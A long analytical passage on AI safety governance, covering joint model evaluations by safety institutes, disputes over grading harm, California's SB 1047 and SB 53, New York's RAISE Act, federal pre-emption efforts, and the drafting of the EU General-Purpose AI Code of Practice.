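In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. This cooperation between rivals is consistent with the support for mutual scrutiny among company staff in 2023. But unlike the three institutes, the two companies did not both run the same test on the same model, so the pilot could not show whether their measurements would have matched.

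### Deciding what counts as harm

The government institutes found it harder to agree on which answers were harmful. In early 2025 they tested two open models in ten languages, on subjects such as privacy and crime. For the part on hacking, they had agreed on prompts and software at the start, which saved time later. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), graders in the multilingual part still had room for interpretation, even with detailed guides and within a single language.

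*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared these human grades with those of an AI model acting as a judge. The two differed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. Most often, they disagreed over answers in which the tested model gave a warning and then helped anyway. For instance, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

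The right answer can also depend on a country's law. One prompt was meant to get a model to copy *The Waste Land* illegally. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poems had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt could not test for copyright infringement there.

The exercise on AI agents raised similar problems. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases and another in 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another. They were unsure, for example, whether an agent may send somebody's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. More testing will not answer that question. The institutes could settle it by writing a rule in advance, as Seah and colleagues recommend, but they would first have to agree on the rule.

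The measurements still have some value. Vij and colleagues found that when a model's answers got different grades in English and in another language, over 80% of the mismatches came from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders' subjective judgement.

Agreement on a common definition of harm may also reflect who ran the exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the institutes' roles in all three published joint exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the exercise on agents, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own instruments. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the last of which Kenya's staff were checking.

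Canada's institute has no record of running models in these exercises either, so a lack of money is not the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether either country had wanted a larger role. Working within someone else's framework does not show that a member would have chosen it. The United States, which helped lead the pilot, did not take part in the exercise on agents.

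### What companies keep to themselves

The institutes could resolve their difference over the maths test because they showed each other their code, which developers seldom do. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Those who worked in industry said their employers based decisions on internal tests, records of how people used the product, and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, rather than on published benchmarks. Outsiders rarely see the internal tests.

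Builders of public benchmarks don't get information back either. One put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any developer used it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five updated his benchmark regularly. He also complained that a bad score has no clear consequences, and suspected that companies publish benchmarks partly for public relations.

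Five people cannot represent a whole industry, and the researchers found these five through their own contacts and social media. They had worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language, and companies may share more or less about tests for hacking or biological weapons. Still, if the pattern is common, outsiders and developers are arguing from different evidence, and some disputes that look like conflicts of interest may persist only because one side has not seen the data.

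Some of this secrecy is legitimate. Once a test prompt is public, it will soon end up in developers' training data, and a model may then pass because it was trained on the question. An evaluator with no commercial interests would also keep the prompts private. But this does not explain why companies say so little about their methods. They could describe them in general terms without revealing any prompts, as Li and colleagues ask them to.

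*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to companies' private information so they can check the companies' claims. That would help regulators and customers know whom to trust. But the people who build public tests would still not learn what companies have found to work unless the auditors could pass on some general lessons.

### Which disputes evidence could settle

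Experts hardly disagree about whether to test at all, the first of the four levels of agreement, so there is little left for evidence or concessions to resolve.

How to test is mostly a factual question. The best evidence is the pilot, where a real gap between the testers almost disappeared once they shared their work. This conclusion is fairly secure for public institutes with no stake in the score. A developer and a regulator might not converge as easily, because they would also have to decide how much effort to put into the test and which tasks to include, and both choices could determine whether a rule applies.

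Deciding which results count as dangerous involves both facts and interests. Evaluators can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but where to set the threshold for danger depends on how much risk people will accept and who bears it. OpenAI and AISI could agree on GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating because both applied OpenAI's own threshold, so they only had to settle the facts.

Disagreement over what must happen after a dangerous test result seems to come mostly from conflicting interests and values. In a 2023 survey, company staff rated pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities 1.4 on average, compared with 1.9 among other respondents. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction, since companies would bear the cost of a pause. People also disagree for reasons other than profit. In the policy Delphi, 48% thought severe safety restrictions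 on larger models were desirable and 24% thought they were undesirable, though only two of the 22 people who answered that round worked in industry.

This last judgement is the least certain of the four, because nobody in these studies gave developers, regulators and advocates the same results and watched them decide what to do. Somebody could try this before a major release. Each party would privately write down how likely it thinks serious harm is and what should happen to the model, then see all the evidence, discuss it and answer again. If their risk estimates and recommendations both converged, the dispute was largely about facts. If only the estimates converged, more evidence would not help, and the parties would need a bargain or a ruling.

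## Does a credible threat of law change what developers accept?

The parties may disagree about what must follow a dangerous test result mainly because their interests conflict. If so, new evidence should shift developers' positions less than a change in what they expect legislators to do. American states offer a rough test of this, because from 2024 to 2026 mostly the same developers faced a series of bills on similar subjects while the chance of a strict law rose and fell.

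### What SB 1047 would have required

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training began and to be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

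If test results showed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing it. The developer would have first judged whether the risk was unreasonable, but the state's attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court.

Legislators changed the bill substantially. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed outside audits from 2028. An earlier version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have made developers certify to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, that they were complying, under penalty of perjury. The final version replaced the perjury clause with a signed statement and dropped the division, which developers could welcome, but it brought the audits forward to 2026.

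Developers were split. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener in August 2024, arguing that Congress should make such rules. Anthropic had asked for changes and got several of them. It wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom the same month that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain of this.

### The veto and the expert report

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it did not account for whether a system was being used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on better evidence, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted". Developers could therefore expect a milder law, probably soon.

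California Governor Gavin Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune* in the summer of 2024, so it was hard to dismiss the group as supporters of the bill.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with academics, industry and civil society each sending at least a quarter. Some commenters thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil firms, because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. Others disagreed about whether a law should use computing power to decide which models it covers, though everyone who raised this admitted that computing power had serious flaws as a measure.

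Bommasani and colleagues kept most of their positions in the final report of June 2025, but they criticised computing thresholds more strongly and put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents. They also added new evidence of danger, including OpenAI's statement in April that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

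The report did not endorse any bill, but it called outside risk assessment "essential" and recommended legal protection for independent researchers who test models. It also warned legislators against using company size to decide whom to regulate, because small developers can build risky models.

### What SB 53 kept and what it left out

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0. That summer he announced he was expanding it into a wider effort on transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Here is how the law Newsom signed in September compares with the bill he had vetoed.

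| Provision | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess each model before release and keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Publish and follow an approach of the developer's own choosing |
| Dangerous results | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Whatever the developer's framework says |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers must say how far outsiders took part |
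| Publication | Safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, mostly after actual harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
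| Liability | A duty to take reasonable care; the state can sue for damages | No such duty, but a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also left out the shutdown requirement, the checks data centres would have had to make on large customers, and a nine-member board with power to approve regulations. It added confidential summaries of the risks from models companies use internally, and a channel for the public to report incidents.

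Some differences between SB 1047 and SB 53 are larger than they look. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, theft counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, a violation of SB 1047 that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a fine of $10 million. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

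A company's duty to follow its own framework is also fairly weak. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a company can change a framework it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The last-minute concessions

SB 53 was stricter until about a week before it passed. The bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes that the bill's backers made "to address opposition concerns". The backers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a danger is not protected. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and made the risk assessments of internally used models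 confidential.

These concessions did not end industry opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. They wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and considered quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions.

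Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of SB 53's supporters. It contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many rivals already followed. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. Shen and Lim write in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that other companies stayed divided.

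The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes Newsom's signing statement as a call for other states to use the law as a blueprint. Yet, as the trade associations pointed out, SB 53 has the feature he had criticised in SB 1047. It too covers only models that take enormous computing power to train, and it puts its main duties on an even smaller group of companies. His published objection therefore only partly explains his change of mind, and the lower cost to developers probably explains more of it.

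### New York follows California down

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required safety frameworks and incident reports, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it protected contractors as well as employees when they reported dangers. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

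Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. Her office announced maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original figures. The 2026 amendments aligned most of the text with California's law. They kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created a state office to oversee large developers.

Hochul could still veto the bill after it passed both chambers, and by December she could point to a milder law in California. Developers then had to convince her only that New York should match that law, rather than that it needed no law at all. The strength of a legislative threat depends on what the governor would sign, and in both states that was a good deal weaker than what legislators first wrote.

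SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Its enforcement is hard for outsiders to judge because only the attorney general can seek penalties and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. New York's act takes effect the same month, so its regulators have had no violations to punish.

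### What happens if Washington overrides the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that replaces them. Even the possibility of pre-emption means developers expect to lose less from a state law, so they will probably concede less in talks to avoid one.

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws failed while California was still working on SB 53. The House of Representatives had approved a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).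 In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

States mostly kept legislating after the executive order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the following summer. The exception was Colorado, where legislators facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI replaced their 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements. The Colorado law covers automated decisions about people, so the change is weak evidence about frontier developers, but it suggests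 that threats can influence legislators as well as companies.

The negotiation then moved to Congress, and the states' laws gave developers a reason to want a deal. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

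Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November 2026, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but states could keep stricter ones.

Developers could lose their main reason to agree to a federal audit rule if it is only a floor, meaning that stricter state laws stay in force. Suppose state laws cost a developer $8 million a year and the federal rule would cost $5 million. If the federal rule replaces the state laws, the developer saves $3 million. If the state laws stay, the developer may have to pay for both, $13 million in all, and would do better with no federal law. A developer might still support a floor if it expected the federal rule to satisfy most states,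 or if it wanted its less careful rivals to face the same audits.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the California, New York or Illinois laws, and Broadband Breakfast describes a court ruling on the administration's theories as still to come. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, but the president can veto their bills. California's SB 53 already allows for federal rules. It does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the state can let developers meet its incident-reporting requirement by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

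### Which explanation fits

The history of a single provision, the outside audit, is the best evidence on how far threats matter, because legislators kept proposing it.

| Proposal | Outside audit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text, 2024 | Yearly from 2026 | Governor vetoed the bill |
| SB 53, before September 2025 | From 2030 | Backers removed it to reduce opposition |
| Illinois law, July 2026 | Yearly | In the signed law |
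| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Twice a year | House Democrats rejected the draft |

This pattern fits the view that consensus is a bargain made under the threat of law. Audits burden developers more than publishing a document does, so Wiener dropped them first when he needed a bill that Newsom would sign. They came back in Congress when legislators could offer developers relief from state laws in return. The bargaining view also explains why Anthropic gave a milder bill warmer support.

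This view does less to explain the behavior of the trade associations. They kept opposing SB 53 after winning most of the concessions, so if the bill was a bargain, they were not a party to it. California's legislators could pass it without their support. The deal, if there was one, was mainly between Wiener and Governor Newsom, who did not want to drive away developers. These events are therefore better evidence that legislators weaken bills to avoid a veto than that developers agree to rules because they fear a law. It is also hard to identify what worse outcome would have pushed Anthropic to support SB 53, since Newsom had already rejected the stricter bill. New York's unsigned act may have played a part, but Anthropic did not give that as a reason.

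The expert report's persuasiveness explains the form of SB 53 well. The law follows the report in relying on disclosure, starting with a narrow set of reportable incidents, and combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public. Legislators cited the report in the text of the law, and Anthropic and the trade associations both quoted it to support their positions.

But both sides could quote the report because each chose the parts it liked. The report called outside assessment essential, but the legislature dropped the audits three months later, though no new evidence against them had appeared in that time. It also advised against thresholds based on company size, but the legislature raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The legislature did not follow the experts' advice where it would have cost developers a lot. It is also unclear whose mind the report changed,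 since Newsom had already said in his veto message that he wanted safety protocols. The report may have given him the grounds he needed to sign a law he already wanted in some form.

The remaining possibility is that developers accepted legal requirements only for what they were already doing. Anthropic and the legislature, in its findings, both said nearly as much. This would explain why SB 53 requires frameworks and system cards, and why its penalty could be so small.

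The argument that developers already met these duties does not explain why their trade associations fought so hard over them. Developers were less open than the argument implies. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of 14 leading developers, whose average score was 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they did about them. SB 53 also requires things that voluntary frameworks did not, such as confidential reports to the state on internal use.

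Anthropic also said that unless existing practice was written into law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures. A company that expects to keep its promises gains from a law that stops rivals from breaking theirs. It therefore has a reason to support the law even without a threat, much like the firms in one case of Laufer and colleagues' model, which want regulation because it makes their promises believable.

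The three explanations probably apply to different parts of the law. Most of its content came from existing practice and much of its structure came from the report, while bargaining decided which expensive provisions survived. The evidence for the role of bargaining is fairly strong, because the committee recorded both the cuts and the reason for them. The evidence that a stronger threat makes developers accept more is weaker. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, so Anthropic may have supported it more fully only because it would cost less to comply with.

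OpenAI's record has the same problem. It opposed SB 1047, which included audits, and two years later supported California's two laws on AI auditors. The bargaining view would predict this shift, since by then Illinois had required audits and Congress was discussing them. But OpenAI's models had also become far better at hacking, and it was already using outside evaluators. A cleaner test would have the same developer respond to the same proposal twice, with only its chance of passing changed. Developers' responses will come close to that if Congress takes up twice-yearly audits again in 2027 with the same audit requirements and the same terms on state law.

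## Does a seat at the table change the text? The EU code of practice

In California and New York, developers negotiated over what a law would contain and whether a governor would sign it. In the European Union, the law was already in force when the main talks began, and the parties had to agree on how developers could comply with it. The drafters published three versions before the final one, and in the second they noted participants' objections, so readers can trace a provision through the drafts and often see whose requests succeeded.

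### What the law requires and what the code adds

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models "with systemic risk", the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55(1), which the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces, gives developers of these models four duties. They must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models); and protect the models from theft and attack. The article does not name any particular test or set a limit on acceptable risk.

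Article 56 provides for a code of practice to supply the details until European standards bodies finish formal standards, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

The duties apply to developers whether or not they sign the code. A signatory can point to the code's measures when the AI Office asks how it complies. A company that does not sign must design its own method and show that it works equally well. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, expect this to take much more effort. The Commission has promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But signing does not guarantee safety from prosecution, since all three drafts contained a warning that following the code is not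 "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

The rules on systemic risk apply to few companies. The drafters expected them to cover between 5 and 15 at any one time. In March 2025 Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, cited an estimate that about 25 models fell under them. Marcus added that compliance would take only a small fraction of the computing power needed to train such a model.

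### How the drafting worked

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on California's expert report. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance.

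The process opened on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published their first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned, and participants had 19 days to respond.

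In each round, participants filled in a form and attended working group meetings, and developers also met the experts in separate workshops. The first-round form, the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), had a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5 and a 2,000-character limit for comments on the draft as a whole. The experts also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. The experts delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and three weeks before developers' duties began.

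In its closing message, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses. The stakeholder figure is compatible with the 1,000 at the launch if it includes everyone who joined later. Both figures probably count people rather than organisations, since Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* puts the number of organisations at nearly 400.

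The 18 meetings include plenaries but not the workshops for developers. In January 2025 the working groups held five sessions, because one group discussed transparency and copyright on separate days. Five sessions in each of three rounds, plus three plenaries, would make 18.

The response counts are harder to match. The AI Office received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, which add up to 1,117. The third draft drew nearly 500 responses if the office's own total includes the consultation, or more than 900 if it doesn't. The higher figure seems unlikely after two rounds of about 350.

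### Three provisions, draft by draft

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing, with no stated exemptions | Only if the developer cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that complies, or the developer finds no qualified evaluator |
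| Publication | Safety framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, or a system card in place of the report | Only what is necessary for assessing and reducing risks | Summaries, when needed to reduce risks, with an exemption for models as safe as existing ones |
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six | Five | Four | Four |

#### Outside evaluation

The experts attached open questions to the first draft, including when outside testing would be unnecessary and who would be a suitable evaluator. In response, developers objected that there were too few established evaluators and that the work would be onerous, according to the drafters' notes in the second draft. They also feared that the rule would in practice require them to get permission before each release. Other participants, whom the notes do not identify, wanted mandatory outside testing before any release.

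The second draft was a compromise that leaned towards the developers. It limited outside assessment to certain cases, and a company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own staff. A company could also reject an assessor's advice if it recorded the disagreement. The experts also moved the deadline for sending safety reports to the AI Office from before a model's release to the day of release, citing developers' fear of a permission system.

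Industry still wanted further changes. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to giving outsiders computing power, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access to models after release. It said this went far beyond current practice, in which companies give a few chosen evaluators access under strict conditions.

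The third draft nevertheless made outside assessment the general rule, and Marcus welcomed the change because developers would find it harder to exempt themselves. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another industry paper in the register, then asked that the code encourage outside assessment rather than require it, arguing that the Act allows either internal or external testing.

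The paper proposed encouraging outside assessment only if the model posed additional risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. Under the second draft, either of the first two conditions was enough to make outside assessment a requirement. Under the paper's proposal, a large developer with a good safety team would not even have been encouraged to seek outside assessment, however dangerous its new model was. Some of the paper's smaller objections were more reasonable. For example, it criticized the third draft for mentioning a doctorate as a qualification for evaluation staff, although nobody had shown that people with doctorates test models better.

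The experts refused the main request. Appendix 3.5 of the final safety chapter requires independent outside evaluators, with the two exemptions in the table, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The exemption for developers who cannot find an evaluator could be large, because a developer that dislikes outside testing has little reason to search hard. Its effect depends heavily on whether the AI Office checks how thoroughly developers search.

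#### Publishing safety information

Developers had more success with publication. They told the experts that publishing their reports on each model was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In the second draft, the experts let them instead publish system cards, which most leading developers already issued. In their notes, the experts also presented permission to withhold commercially sensitive information as a concession, but the first draft had already contained it in almost the same words.

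The second draft was stricter in one respect, proposing that companies publish their reports within five days of a model's release. That deadline was one of many "key performance indicators", all of which the experts dropped in the third draft.

The third draft also contained a much larger concession. Developers would have to publish safety information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". A company could argue that the public cannot help to reduce a particular risk and then publish nothing about it. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the requirement was narrowed. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objects that weaker transparency would hurt smaller organisations. Hugging Face hosts AI models and was on the list for the developers' workshops, so the developers did not all want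 to publish less.

The final text kept only summaries. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers publish them when doing so is needed to reduce risks, and models "similarly safe or safer" than existing ones are exempt.

The practical loss may be smaller than it looks, because two months later California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish similar information, which Europeans can also read. The concession matters more for developers that are covered by the EU's rules but not by SB 53's strictest requirements.

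#### The list of risks

The first draft required every developer to assess six risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft reduced these to five by treating the automation of AI research as part of loss of control. It also separately listed risks that developers had to consider but could decide not to pursue, such as privacy violations and infrastructure accidents.

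Campaigners disliked this second list. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, complained that companies could treat harms to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. But the first draft had been even weaker on most of these risks, saying only that developers "may identify" them. The drafters did not record who had asked for the new arrangement.

In the third draft, the experts moved discrimination to the list of risks with weaker assessment requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers in which Google and Microsoft had requested this change in identical wording. Developers would now have to assess discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest pointed out that the developers would decide what was foreseeable.

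A legal argument also supported the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas much simpler software can discriminate on a large scale. An opponent could answer that a widely used model may spread the same bias to thousands of products, a danger the Act's definition also mentions.

The industry paper on the third draft also asked the experts to move harmful manipulation to a weaker list, arguing that it depends mostly on how a product uses a model. The experts declined, and the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), kept it alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The European Partnership for Democracy, in *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, welcomed the explicit mention of manipulation but found the wording too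 vague to protect elections.

### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, published a joint investigation shortly before the May deadline. They argued that developers had far better access to the experts than anyone else. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' workshops.

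About 350 other organisations had to rely on larger meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted for their favourites, and the AI Office usually took the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat, but could react to speakers with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, could not get a list of participants, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked for allies afterwards.

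In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission promised to share workshop minutes with everybody, but the investigators' sources said it did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

The investigators also criticised the Commission for hiring three consultancies and research bodies with ties to developers to help run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. According to insiders, the contractors managed meetings and reviewed or summarised some of the written comments, though nobody has shown that they distorted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could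 be a problem for democratic legitimacy.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had been able to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe workshops for developers. A better defence would be that developers are the ones who must follow the rules and know which are workable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

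Both sides also complained of being outnumbered. European Partnership for Democracy reports that civil society made up only 11% of participants and industry nearly half. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Both claims can be true, because "industry" includes many companies that buy AI models or build products on them, and their interests often differ from Google's. Head counts are also a poor measure of influence when 13 experts choose the wording. The number of staff a group has matters more, and many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the whole process.

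Some groups considered leaving, and Reporters Without Borders did leave, as the privacy advocates had left the American talks on facial recognition. Others stayed because they feared the text would become weaker without them. One representative worried that staying let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result.

The most serious complaint came after the experts had finished. Five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped lead its work on the Act, alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to the public transparency rules and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. Andrews quotes their letter, in which they asked why most developers had reportedly received the full final draft while the Parliament had not been consulted. Nemitz and Oueslati had made a similar allegation ten days before publication. The two accounts may not be independent,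 since they could rest on the same sources.

Benifei did not consider the code a complete defeat. He said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also said developers had no excuse for not following the code, since they had "obtained important concessions". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, defended the text, saying that stakeholders had designed it together and that it matched their needs.

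Industry groups' main objection throughout was that the drafts went beyond the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and industry groups complained in their paper on that draft that asking companies to devote a fixed share of engineering hours to testing would lock in methods that might soon be out of date. The Computer & Communications Industry Association still found the final text too prescriptive, though it acknowledged that the safety measures were more streamlined. The American government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, and the heads of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the rules.

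### Why a signature was worth something

A voluntary code looks like a failure if the main companies refuse to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati, one of them a retired Commission official, argued that some people in the EU had judged the code's success by whether large American companies signed it, which allowed those companies to demand a weaker text in return. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers did not want to give developers everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

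A developer's threat to refuse to sign is believable only if refusing is cheap. Suppose that following the code would cost a developer $10 million a year and that proving compliance another way would cost $12 million. If the AI Office could enforce the new duties from the first day, signing would be cheaper and the threat would be a bluff. But the AI Office could not enforce them until a year after they began. A developer willing to ignore them for that year could refuse to sign, spend nothing until enforcement started, and pay $12 million a year from then on.

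| Over three years | Cost of signing | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement from the first day | $30 million | $36 million |
| Enforcement after one year | $30 million | $24 million |

The delay improved this developer's fallback, so the drafters would have to bring the code's cost below $8 million a year, rather than $12 million, to win its signature. The real effect was probably smaller, because the example leaves out the damage to the company's reputation and assumes that the AI Office would not later punish it for the first year.

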